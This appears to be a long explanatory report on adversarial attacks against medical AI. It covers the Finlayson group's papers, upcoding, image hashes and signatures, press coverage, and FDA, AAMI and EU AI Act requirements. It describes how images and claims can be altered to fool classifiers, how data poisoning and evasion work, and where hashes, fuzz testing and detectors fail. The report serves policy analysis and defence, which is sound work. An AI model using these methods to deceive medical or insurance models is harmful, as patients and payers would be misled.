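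The article's text example concerns opioids. Insurers had begun to refuse some opioid prescriptions based on risk scores that a model calculates for each patient or doctor. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient badly needs OxyContin but expects a refusal. The doctor could enter phrases or billing codes chosen to guarantee approval. In their illustration, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" lowers the patient's risk from high to low. Nobody had tried this on a real system. The second replacement also isn't quite a synonym, because US diagnosis codes list alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence separately.

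The group calls some adversarial attacks ethically ambiguous because the doctor in this story wants to help the patient. But the insurer introduced the risk score because doctors were prescribing too many opioids, and many of them presumably also felt certain they were helping. The same phrases would also work just as well for someone selling prescriptions.

### Why the argument moved from images to claims

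The 2018 paper was for computer scientists. Finlayson explains in his FAQ that he and his colleagues wanted security researchers to think about hospitals as well as self-driving cars, and that they chose images because most of the prominent work on both adversarial attacks and medical AI involved images. Readers then objected, by email and on Twitter, that the scenarios were unrealistic. Finlayson found the objections reasonable and says they partly prompted the change of focus. The group also gained three co-authors who were not medical researchers: Jonathan Zittrain and John Bowers from Harvard Law School, and Joichi Ito from the MIT Media Lab.

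The group later decided that they had been looking at the wrong software. Most machine learning in the health care industry was used not for diagnosis but by insurance companies, to make first decisions on whether to pay claims. People were already manipulating the input to those systems. Finlayson conceded that attacks on image software weren't "that realistic today", because he couldn't find any insurer or regulator that used such software for approvals. The *Science* article does say that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as proof, but that doesn't mean they were running classifiers on the images.

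Upcoding was the main example of existing manipulation. Some doctors exaggerate how long a patient was under anaesthesia, and the 2018 paper cites reporting that some bill for the most expensive type of visit more than 90% of the time. Many providers stay within the rules, but several codes may fit the same patient and insurers rarely explain a refusal, so billing staff learn by trial and error which combinations insurers accept. According to Finlayson, hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and some were already investing in software to optimise it.

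The article's most striking example of this grey area is advice from the Endocrine Society, a medical association, on coding metabolic syndrome. This is a cluster of problems such as obesity, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. Finlayson and colleagues report that the society advised doctors on its website not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim, and to list the component diseases instead. In the article's illustration, the insurer rejects a claim with codes for metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity, but approves one that replaces metabolic syndrome with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high blood fats. The codes on the second claim are all true, but it omits metabolic syndrome, which the patient also has.

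The example was already old when the article appeared. The article describes the advice in the present tense but cites a journal article from 2005. Its text also misprints the code as 277.77, though the illustration correctly gives 277.7. *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 277.7* shows that providers could use the code only for services up to 30 September 2015, more than three years before the article came out. Insurers' behaviour may have changed even earlier. In Endocrinology Coding Alert's *ICD-9 Coding Corner* (2004), a billing specialist in Georgia said that insurers had been slow to accept 277.7 but now paid without trouble. The newsletter instead warned doctors not to list obesity as the main diagnosis, because most insurers wouldn't pay for it. The example's details are therefore unreliable, but the newsletter confirms that billing advisers told doctors which true diagnosis to put first.

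Finlayson argues that picking favourable billing codes is an adversarial attack under Gilmer and colleagues' definition, which depends on the adversary's intent rather than the method. He admits that it is "a fairly boring one" in technical terms. This broad definition makes the 2019 argument much easier to defend than the 2018 one, because attacks of this kind certainly happen. They show that billing staff respond to incentives, but are only weak evidence that staff would alter an X-ray. The *Science* article acknowledges that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care.

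The group expected adversarial attacks to merge with the existing practice of choosing billing codes strategically. Staff who now find good combinations by trial and error could use an algorithm to find the set of codes that pays most or is least likely to be refused. If six codes truthfully describe a patient, a provider can submit 63 different combinations of them, ignoring order. A person will try a few of these over the years, while a program with a decent imitation of the insurer's model could score them all at once.

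### What a hash at capture would catch

Finlayson and colleagues didn't expect better algorithms to solve the problem soon, so they proposed to protect the image instead. As soon as an image was taken, the camera or scanner would compute its hash, a short code that a fixed formula produces from all the data in a file. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends a formula called SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code for a scan of any size.

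A crude hash might just add up the brightness of all the pixels. An attacker could defeat it by darkening one pixel for every pixel they brightened, keeping the total unchanged. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different code, so an invisible perturbation is as easy to detect as a forged tumour.

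To help detect fraud, the device would send the code to a store that neither the provider nor the insurer can edit. When the insurer received the image, its software would compute the code again and compare the result with the stored code. A mismatch would mean that the file had changed since capture. The same check would protect patients in the vitrectomy scenario by revealing that the insurer had altered the photograph.

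The method detects changes to the file, and many of the tricks that the group described don't involve any:

| What the sender does | Does the hash reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Adds noise or a forged tumour to the file | Yes |
| Puts a patch on the lens or tilts the camera | No, because the change is already in the original |
| Sends the best of several photographs | No, because each one matches its own code |
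| Sends another patient's photograph | Only if the store also records whose image it is |
| Chooses favourable billing codes or wording | No, because no image has changed |

The 2018 paper acknowledges the problem with lens patches. It also proposes that an independent company process the raw images so that neither providers nor payers could tamper with them in transit, but a lens patch would defeat that too. The table shows a problem for the *Science* article, because the hash would stop an attack that nobody had yet seen but not the practices that the group had shown to be common.

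Hashes also raise false alarms. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that compressing an image or converting it to another format changes its hash even if the picture looks identical. An honest clinic that exports a scan as a JPEG before sending it to an insurer would therefore fail the check. To prevent this, the insurer would have to require the original file, or the clinic would have to log every conversion.

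### How far DICOM signatures have spread

A digital signature removes the need to store the hash separately. The scanner computes the hash, signs it with a secret key and saves the signature in the file. The recipient uses a matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed and that this scanner signed it. DICOM signatures, which date from 2001, can cover all or part of a file.

Very few hospitals seem to use digital signatures, although there appears to be no published count of signed scans. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* pointed out in 2007 that the recipient needs a trustworthy way to find out which public key belongs to which device. This requires a public key infrastructure, a system of authorities that issue and vouch for certificates, and health care had no widespread one. Most imaging devices also didn't support signing when Eichelberg and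 colleagues reviewed the field in 2020, and a supplier had told Mirsky and colleagues that some archives couldn't even encrypt their network traffic.

Recent work shows little sign of change. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) still repeats Mirsky's conclusion that encryption and signatures are the best protection against altered scans. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) proposes a way for image collections to screen submitted chest X-rays, focusing on those with no verifiable record of origin. It combines two software checks of the pixels with a register that marks whether an image's origin is known. An image that passes both checks still counts as unverified until the register confirms its origin.

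Signatures would also need careful design to work against fraud. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that trust in signed content depends on trust in the signer. The hospital is a trustworthy signer when an outsider breaks into an archive, but not when the hospital or clinic is the suspect, because staff who control the scanner's secret key could alter an image and sign it again. The manufacturer would have to lock the key inside the device so that the owner couldn't use it to sign other files. Even then, a valid signature on a photograph taken through a doctored lens would prove only that the camera took it.

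### Regulate now or later?

Finlayson and colleagues suggested putting such measures into practice by extending the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal rules on how laboratories handle and analyse patients' samples. The comparison makes sense, since a lab must be able to show that nobody swapped or contaminated a blood sample. The group wrote in *Science* that regulators could "easily" amend these rules to cover adversarial attacks, but in 2018 they had called system-wide standards of this kind an immense challenge, which seems closer to the truth. The rules deal with laboratories, so regulators would have to extend them to cameras, scanners and archives, and perhaps to insurers, since the insurer does the tampering in one of the scenarios.

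It was harder to decide when to act. The *Science* article borrows the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers kept the network simple and left most problems for users to solve at its edges. Under this principle, which Zittrain had written about in a 2008 book, it is often better to leave a future problem alone until it arrives, because a system without built-in solutions stays simple and flexible. For medical AI, this is an argument for waiting. Regulators who acted in 2019 might have prepared hospitals in time, but they might also have written rules against the wrong attackers and slowed useful technology.

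Finlayson and colleagues didn't fully take either side. They rejected a ban on vulnerable algorithms, because no robust ones were in sight and patients would lose the benefits in the meantime. They favoured small early steps such as the hash. This is a sensible compromise because the hash doesn't require predicting the attack method, although it assumes that attackers will alter the file. In his FAQ, Finlayson suggests deciding where to worry by asking whether the people who send data to an algorithm want something different from the people who run it. He thought that in many medical settings they don't, and that adversarial attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in health care.

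The principle may suit hospitals less well than it suited the internet. Waiting does little harm when users can fix problems quickly, but hospitals change slowly, as the 2018 paper illustrates with diagnosis codes. In 2013 most hospitals still used codes from 1978, although a replacement had existed since 1990. The switch took up to 15 years and cost large medical centres as much as $20 million each. If adding signatures to every scanner took similarly long, a regulator who waited for the first proven case of image fraud would leave insurers exposed to it for years.

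## How did the warning enter the policy discussion?

The warning reached policymakers mostly in 2019, through news reports and professional bodies, and it changed in the process. By then Finlayson's group had shifted its focus from images to insurance claims, but the bodies advising on medical AI still wrote mainly about images. One US government agency credited the group with a recommendation that the group hadn't made.

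### From the trade press to the New York Times

The 2018 preprint first reached people who buy and run hospital equipment. That June, Mitchell (2018), a reporter for the trade site DOTmed, warned that providers, payers and regulators might have to guard against a new kind of fraud. Finlayson told Mitchell his group had been surprised that colleagues in health care IT didn't know about adversarial examples.

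The *Science* article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, got a much larger audience. Metz and Smith (2019) covered it in the New York Times on 21 March, the day it came out. Their first example is somebody changing "a few pixels on a lung scan" to make an AI system detect an illness that isn't there, but in the next paragraph they say the more likely danger is doctors and hospitals manipulating billing or insurance software. This fairly reflects the article's emphasis. The indexers at PubMed, the US government's database of medical papers, read the article the same way and filed it under "Fraud" and "Insurance Claim Review".

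The details in the newspaper are less reliable. It describes a few changed pixels in an image of a lung, but the picture in the researchers' article shows a mole, and the attack changed every pixel slightly. A reader who imagines a few altered pixels might expect an auditor to find them. Metz and Smith also write that the researchers "found" that rotating the image had the same effect, but the group was citing other people's experiments. They say that "lumbago" produced a different diagnosis from "back pain", but the article used those words to illustrate an imaginary opioid risk score. The mistakes about rotation and wording matter most because they present illustrations as results.

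Finlayson told the newspaper that an image a doctor alters to satisfy an insurer's AI could stay in the patient's permanent record and affect later decisions, an argument that isn't in the *Science* article. If a harmless mole were recorded as melanoma, for example, the next doctor might order tests or treatment because of it, so even an attack made purely for money could harm a patient.

The only outside expert in the report is Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton business school, who has studied how people manipulate health care systems. In Medicare Agent News' *Warnings of a Dark Side to A.I. in Health Care* (2019), a blog reprint of the full text, Bastani agrees that manipulation is a significant problem but questions whether AI will make it worse. She points out that adversarial attacks are hard to carry out in the real world, and insurers and regulators might never adopt the kind of algorithm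 vulnerable to them.

Headline writers were less careful. The print edition of the Times ran the story as "A.I. Can Be a Boon to Medicine That Could Easily Go Rogue", although the danger was that people would misuse the software. In *The Dark Side Of Artificial Intelligence*, a digest of the day's health stories, KFF Health News announced an "Ominous Threat Of Vulnerability To Hackers", then said two sentences later that billing manipulation was more likely. MIT News focused its short summary on billing codes. The eHealth Initiative, a US health technology group, reposted *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) without comment and filed it under privacy and cybersecurity, an odd category for an article mostly about people who are allowed to send the data.

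### One article, several recommendations

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* is only three pages long, but its readers drew different conclusions about what to do. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* summarised it in *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks*, the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?* (Ridley, 2019), and the popular science magazine *Cosmos* in *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* (Carne). On 3 April 2019 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, added a two-sentence summary of the article to its patient-safety website.

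| Account | Main danger | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Metz and Smith | Doctors and hospitals manipulate billing or insurance software | Developers and regulators should consider attacks when they build and evaluate AI |
| IEEE Spectrum | Doctors and insurers commit fraud | "Wait, but be ready to defend" |
| Ridley | Users manipulate AI, as they already do with billing codes | Start considering defences now |
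| Carne | False claims, with "expensive, or fatal, consequences" | Involve medical, technical, legal and ethical experts |
| AHRQ | Attacks on diagnostic AI | Regulators should assess devices for resistance to attack |

Carne's word "fatal" has no basis in the article, which doesn't mention deaths. AHRQ's version matters more because it comes from a government agency and includes a specific recommendation for regulators. According to AHRQ, the article suggests that regulatory review of machine-learning devices should "include an assessment of resilience against such attacks".

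Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues mention the FDA because it had approved the first autonomous diagnostic system and was interested in using algorithms to judge clinical trials. They propose extending the rules for hospital laboratories and storing a hash of each image. They come closest to discussing device review when they consider keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they are "adequately resilient", but they think this might do more harm than good.

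AHRQ's suggestion is still reasonable. A regulator could require companies to test their devices against attacks and publish the results without banning devices that do badly. But the idea is closer to the New York Times's sentence about regulators than to anything in the article. AHRQ also left out insurance and fraud, so a reader of its summary would think the article was about diagnosis. Testing diagnostic devices would do nothing about the insurance claims software that most worried the authors.

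IEEE Spectrum's advice to wait probably came partly from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the co-authors. Zittrain told the magazine that the preprint had reminded him of the early 2000s, when security weaknesses were obvious "but not yet often exploited". In *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which he co-founded, he recommends that developers "release and iterate as we learn". The centre adds that trying to prevent every possible attack could delay AI for people in rural areas who have no specialist nearby. The comparison with the early 2000s doesn't clearly favour waiting, because criminals later exploited those weaknesses.

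### "Nowhere close!"

Finlayson wrote his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* partly because he worried that people would misunderstand the article. One of its questions is whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, and his answer is "Nowhere close!" He lists five problems that he thinks of first:

- **Dataset shift:** the patients or equipment differ from those in the training data, so the model becomes less accurate.
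- **Confounding:** the model learns a side effect of how hospitals work instead of a sign of disease.
- **Discriminatory bias:** the model treats some groups of patients unfairly.
- **Overdiagnosis:** doctors find and treat conditions that would never have caused trouble.
- **Job displacement:** software takes over people's work.

Chen, Beam and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*, give a well-known example of confounding, a kind of failure that needs no attacker. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned that patients who also had asthma were at lower risk. Their hospital sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept them alive. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they might have discharged some of the patients in most danger.

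Finlayson wrote about a lesser problem because so few people knew about it. He and his co-authors had talked to senior decision makers at hospitals and insurance companies that were investing heavily in machine learning, and they generally hadn't heard of adversarial examples. He had told Mitchell much the same about health care IT staff nine months earlier. This evidence is anecdotal, since the group didn't run a survey, but it is a sensible reason to publish, because buyers can't judge whether a risk is small if they have never heard of it.

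He also argues that adversarial examples are a reason to distrust a model wherever safety matters, even if no one carries out an attack. They show how the model performs in the worst case and reveal that it hasn't learned which features of an image should not affect the diagnosis.

Finlayson thought attacks by hackers who want to hurt patients were possible but not particularly likely. He wrote that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than ten years, and that few people seemed motivated to do it. The KFF digest with the headline about hackers also included a similar case, in which the FDA had just announced security weaknesses in Medtronic heart implants but knew of no reports that they had led to harm.

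The New York Times report did the most to spread the warning. It said that manipulated billing was likelier than deliberate misdiagnosis, but didn't mention that the lead author considered both less important than several everyday faults of medical AI.

### The radiology societies

Later in 2019, seven organisations, including the American College of Radiology and the European Society of Radiology, published a joint statement on the ethics of AI. Geis, Brady and colleagues (2019) summarise it in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, writing that radiologists are becoming aware of adversarial attacks and that "radiology as a field has no defense against such attacks".

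The statement's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of attack. A radiologist who reads the scan independently is a good defence against an invisible perturbation, and digital signatures for scans had existed since 2001, though hardly anyone used them. The claim is more accurate for forged scans, but the statement doesn't distinguish them from invisible perturbations. It cites four papers on the subject, including Finlayson's 2018 preprint and the study in which Mirsky's group added and removed lung cancers in scans.

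The statement doesn't cite the *Science* article, although the societies had time to include it. They accepted comments on their draft until April 2019, according to Imaging Technology News (2019), and submitted the summary in August. The statement's passage on attacks doesn't mention insurers or billing. Geis and colleagues focus on harm to patients, and they present their advice as questions that anyone responsible for an AI model should be able to answer, such as how they will protect it against malicious attacks and check its security before doctors use it.

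They also want regulatory boards to vet AI tools before use. This and the question about security come closer to the review AHRQ described than anything in the *Science* article. But the statement doesn't specify which attacks a tool should withstand or how accurate it should remain, so a company could answer the question about security without testing its tool against any attacks.

The societies leave two questions open. They want AI to be transparent so that doctors and patients can trust it, but warn that the wrong level of transparency might make it easier to attack. They also ask who is legally responsible when AI harms a patient. They list negligence and criminal behaviour among the possible grounds for liability, but describe the law as "still in flux" and don't discuss who would pay if a third party had tampered with the scan.

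### The National Academy of Medicine

The National Academy of Medicine, which advises the US on health policy, published the fullest treatment of the warning in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a book-length report edited by Matheny, Thadaney Israni and colleagues (2019). The Academy released the report that December and reissued it in 2022. It presents the views of its contributors, not a formal position of the Academy.

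The relevant chapter, by Chen and colleagues, cites both the preprint and the *Science* article. Its second author, Andrew Beam, co-wrote both papers, and Finlayson supplied the illustration, so the chapter isn't independent support. The illustration shows a healthy eye that a model labels as diseased with almost 100% confidence after someone adds noise to the image.

The chapter focuses on images again, and its section on attacks omits the manipulation of billing codes that Beam and his co-authors had described in *Science*. Its two scenarios, about a dishonest provider and a drug company, both come from the preprint. Chen and colleagues call the scenarios unlikely in the near term and offer them as "cautionary examples". They consider excessive hype one of the greatest near-term risks of medical AI.

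One of the chapter's nine closing recommendations is to "develop AI systems with adversaries (bad actors) in mind", which means having friendly experts look for weaknesses before criminals find them. The chapter also repeats the proposal to store a hash of each image at the moment of capture, under standards like those for laboratories. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the chapter's claim that a drug company's changes would be "untraceable", since the hash would reveal them.

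Elsewhere the chapter suggests that health care AI may be better suited in the near term to office work such as billing codes and prior authorisation, where unintended harm is less serious. That may be right about accidents, but the *Science* article found that people were already manipulating their data in these tasks. A hospital or insurer that followed the chapter's advice would therefore start using AI where the incentive to cheat was best documented.

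### The WHO and later reviews

The World Health Organization (WHO) has addressed the subject more generally. FST Media reports that the WHO warned governments in its 2021 guidance about a rise in malicious attacks on developers of health care AI. In 2023 the WHO published a list of considerations for regulators. The announcement of the list, carried by the World Federation of Neurology (2023), includes "cybersecurity threats" among several serious challenges, along with unethical data collection and the spread of bias or misinformation.

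Cybersecurity advice is usually about keeping intruders out. A dermatologist who alters a photograph before sending it to an insurer hasn't broken into anything, so a developer could follow that advice carefully and still build a system that accepts the altered image.

Reviews for doctors continued to repeat the original argument. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 review for radiologists, warns that algorithms may help decide on reimbursement and insurance "in the near future", although Finlayson had written two years earlier that insurers were already using machine learning for first decisions on claims.

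In 2023 Zbrzezny and Grzybowski restated the preprint's argument for an audience of eye doctors and accidentally turned one of its predictions into a recommendation. Finlayson and colleagues had predicted that developers would probably have to publish their network designs to win approval, and that this would make targeted attacks easier. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski wrote instead that "models should be made public to provide transparency and enable more targeted attacks".

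## What do device regulators now ask for?

US and EU regulators both address adversarial examples in their texts on medical AI, but neither sets a minimum accuracy that a device must keep under attack. The US text is still a draft, and the EU requirement won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. A separate US law has required device makers to guard against hackers since 2023, but it doesn't mention AI. There is little sign that the Harvard and MIT warning influenced any of these measures. US device rules also mostly don't cover insurers' software, which worried Finlayson's group most.

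### Section 524B and the "cyber device"

Congress added section 524B to US device law in December 2022, and it took effect the following March. It applies when a company seeks FDA permission to sell a "cyber device". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines this as a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. IDx-DR, which sends retinal photographs to a cloud server, would fit the definition, although the FDA authorised it before the law existed.

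The company has three main duties:

1. It must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with security weaknesses after the device goes on sale.
2. It must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, and it must release patches. Known weaknesses that are unacceptable but not critical can wait for a regular update. Critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible.
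3. It must list the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

These duties suit ordinary software flaws. If a device has an easily guessed password, the manufacturer can change it without affecting the diagnosis. No comparable patch exists for an adversarial weakness, because even adversarial training removes only part of it.

The law also doesn't specify whether a pretrained network counts as a software component. This matters because attacks can transfer more easily between models with the same pretraining. If the component lists included pretrained networks, a hospital could see which of its devices share one and might be vulnerable to the same attack. The FDA recommends giving the list to users, but Bortsova's group advised companies to keep their network designs secret.

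### The final guidance of February 2026

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is the FDA's final guidance on how to meet these duties. It differs little from the June 2025 version it replaced. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that the FDA replaced references to its old quality rules with references to the new ones. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA issued the revision as "Level 2" guidance, a category for minor changes and clarifications.

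The guidance isn't binding, but it can affect whether a product reaches the market. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full text, includes an example in which a company wants to sell alarm software for a nursing station. The FDA notices that the software lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat and asks for more evidence. If the evidence is inadequate, the FDA would probably find that the software isn't equivalent to the older product it was compared with, which would block that route to market.

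The FDA mentions AI only in passing, in a sentence about the kinds of device covered, but several of its recommendations apply to altered scans. It tells manufacturers to treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that "an adversary controls the network" and can change the data passing through it. Mirsky's group did almost exactly this with the small computer they hid in a radiology department. A manufacturer that follows the advice can't rely on the hospital's firewall to protect scans from tampering.

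The device should therefore check that incoming data came from a trusted source and that nobody changed it on the way. The FDA warns against using cyclic redundancy checks for this. These simple checksums catch accidental errors, but an attacker can alter a file so that its checksum still matches. A cryptographic signature would reveal such a change, but the AI's manufacturer can't arrange this alone, because the scanner must sign the images before the AI software can verify them.

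Signatures also don't help if the image was misleading before anyone signed it. The FDA acknowledges that cryptographic schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". It recommends also checking that incoming data has the expected format and, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits. Such checks could stop an absurd drug dose, but not an attacker who changes a pixel's brightness from 128 to 131, since both values are normal.

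The FDA's approach to risk gives more support to people who worry about adversarial examples. In ordinary safety analysis, a company estimates how often a part will fail, partly from past failures. The FDA considers this impossible for security incidents, so it asks companies to assess how easily somebody could exploit a weakness. It suggests assuming the worst case or justifying a milder assumption. A company therefore can't dismiss adversarial examples by pointing out that nobody has used them against a hospital, and it has a reason to run white-box tests. But the guidance leaves the company to think of adversarial examples itself.

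One FDA recommendation fits neural networks badly. It lets companies submit less paperwork for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as new materials, new sterilisation methods, and changes to an algorithm that don't alter the software's structure or connections. This is reasonable for conventional programs, but retraining a neural network can affect its security without changing its design. Adversarial training made Ghaffari Laleh's kidney cancer model much harder to fool in this way, and retraining for some other purpose could presumably make a model easier to fool. The guidance doesn't make clear whether "algorithm" includes a network's weights, though, and the FDA does intend to consider known security concerns whatever the change.

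### Seven AI risks in the January 2025 draft

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with adversarial examples directly. This draft guidance covers the whole life of an AI device, from collecting the training data to monitoring the product after sale. Its chapter on cybersecurity gives seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect:

| Risk | What an attacker could do |
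|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add false or altered data, for example to corrupt diagnoses |
| Model inversion or stealing | Use forged data to copy the model or infer details about it |
| Model evasion | Design or alter inputs so that the model misclassifies them |
| Data leakage | Get at private training data or patients' data |
| Overfitting | Make the model fit its data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data |
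| Model bias | Tamper with training data to create bias, or exploit a bias that already exists |
| Performance drift | Shift the input data gradually so that the model becomes less accurate |

Security researchers call what an adversarial example does "model evasion." The FDA also mentions adversarial attacks in its descriptions of overfitting, bias and drift, so the seven risks overlap. The list mixes methods of attack, such as poisoning, with faults that models often develop without an attacker, such as drift. Routine monitoring for drift might miss deliberate attacks, since altering a handful of images would barely change the average accuracy, but a company could easily conclude from the list that it covers both.

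The FDA asks companies to include AI risks in their threat model and security risk assessment. They should also describe the controls that protect their data, such as encryption and access limits, and explain why their security tests suit the risks of their model. The tests should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing.

### Why fuzz testing misses adversarial examples

Fuzz testing checks how a program handles malformed or unexpected data, such as an image file with half the data missing or one full of random pixels. It is a good way to find crashes but a very poor way to find adversarial examples.

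The imaginary linear classifier with 150,528 inputs and weights of 0.01 shows why. Suppose it gives a healthy image a score of −2, so that an attacker has to raise the score by 2 to reach a 50% probability of disease. Moving every input by 0.02 in the most harmful direction is more than enough, since it adds about 30. If a fuzzing program chooses each direction at random instead, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of raising the score by 2 or more to

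exp( −2² / (2 × 150,528 × 0.0002²) ) ≈ 10⁻¹⁴⁴.

Here 0.0002 is the effect of moving one input (0.01 × 0.02). At these odds, no realistic amount of random testing would find a harmful perturbation, although the attacker can calculate one in a single step. The exact figure doesn't carry over to deep networks, but Bortsova's shuffled perturbations fit the same pattern because they did almost no damage.

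Penetration testing is more promising because the tester tries to break the product as an attacker would, and could use PGD. In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA asks for a report on who the testers were, how independent they were, what methods they used and what they found. Neither document specifies an attack on the model itself, a perturbation size or an acceptable loss of accuracy, so a team could spend the whole test on passwords and network connections. An FDA reviewer could then object that the tests don't address the model's risks, but the company wouldn't have broken any specific rule.

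The FDA suggests that companies "consider" defending against evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. It warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks companies to explain how they handle the trade-off. This is sound advice, because a small loss of accuracy affects every patient even if an attack never comes. The draft also recommends adversarial training against data poisoning, which is odd because such training doesn't clean up corrupted data.

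Outsiders may never learn how a device did in these tests. The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises, and the draft encourages companies to describe their AI models there, leaving out trade secrets. But companies are to file their security evidence in a separate "Cybersecurity/Interoperability" part of the application. If a summary contains no adversarial test results, the company may have run no such tests or may have reported them only to the FDA. Hospitals can't rely on the summaries to find out which of two products is harder to fool.

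### Still a draft

The FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025 and had not finalised it by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version could change the list of risks or the recommended tests, and it would not be binding.

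The same plan includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and vision-language models. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which creates no duties for companies. The agency asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Manipulated inputs would fit under any of these topics, but the agency didn't single them out when it announced the main ones.

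The 2025 draft would be a poor substitute. A sentence hidden in an image arguably counts as model evasion, since it alters the input to deceive the model. But a simple input check wouldn't stop it, because an image containing text is a valid file and real scans often contain text. Training a model to withstand pixel noise wouldn't necessarily teach it to ignore written instructions either.

### The AAMI reports and reviewers' questions

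The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US body that writes standards for medical equipment, gives more detailed advice. It published its first guide to the risks of machine learning as a quick report in 2022. AAMI (2023) then reissued it with the British Standards Institution as a fuller technical report. GlobalSpec's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) shows that the technical report lists cybersecurity, along with bias and health inequity, among the risks unique to machine learning or increased by it. An international guide, described in iTeh Standards' *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, has a similar list.

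In 2025 AAMI published CR515, a report devoted to security. According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, it covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently from other software. It includes 15 types of threat, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. One is "adversarial evasion", or inputs crafted to cause misclassification while the device is in use. Another is tampering with the model's output, which would include changing the result without altering the scan.

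AAMI (2026) explains that its committee chose a short "consensus report" over a full standard because the threats were developing quickly. In February 2026 the FDA added the report, CR515, to its list of recognised standards, so a company can now cite it in an application as evidence that it has dealt with these threats.

Following a recognised standard is officially voluntary, but Eric Henry, a compliance consultant, told Arnett, editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, that he has seen the FDA copy passages from such standards into letters telling companies what their applications lack. Henry expects the FDA to make companies show that they have taken CR515 into account. He also criticises the report for not explaining how its advice fits into the usual process of designing medical software, so two companies might apply it quite differently. He recommends that hospitals ask suppliers which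 threats they modelled and what they assumed about incoming data. The second question is particularly useful for adversarial attacks, because a supplier that assumes every image is genuine probably hasn't tested altered ones.

Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA reviewers' questions about AI security since the draft guidance and CR515 came out. Some companies were surprised to be asked about products with only a USB port and no internet connection, but the FDA's cybersecurity guidance treats a USB port as a way to connect to the internet, whether or not the manufacturer intended it.

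The firm gives no numbers, and it benefits when companies feel they need advice. Its examples of the new questions are about control of data, data poisoning and access to personal information, not altered images. These are only examples, but they suggest that reviewers may be more concerned with how a company handles its data than with how the finished model responds to an altered scan. The firm also writes that the FDA "recommends" adversarial training, which is a little stronger than the draft's "consider".

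### The EU's Article 15

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that names adversarial examples. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

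The EU's AI Act applies to medical devices through the older Medical Device Regulation. Under that regulation, most software that helps doctors diagnose patients needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The AI Act classes any AI device that needs this approval as high-risk. The notified body can check both sets of requirements together, so the manufacturer doesn't need two separate approvals.

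The two laws overlap on security, but the older one is less specific. It requires manufacturers to protect devices against unauthorised access, which would cover an intruder who reaches the AI through a hospital's network. It doesn't mention inputs that mislead a model, so a manufacturer could meet its security requirements with good passwords and encryption without ever testing such inputs. From 2028, a notified body will have a clear legal basis for asking about adversarial examples.

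It isn't clear how much the notified body can demand. A manufacturer can cite the words "where appropriate" to argue that an attack is too unlikely to justify an expensive defence. The Act sets no size of perturbation and no minimum accuracy under attack, and leaves such details to technical standards. Without any number, two notified bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same device. But a fixed test would soon be out of date, and manufacturers might train their models only to pass it, much as the detectors for altered medical images worked only until Yao and colleagues designed an attack to get past them.

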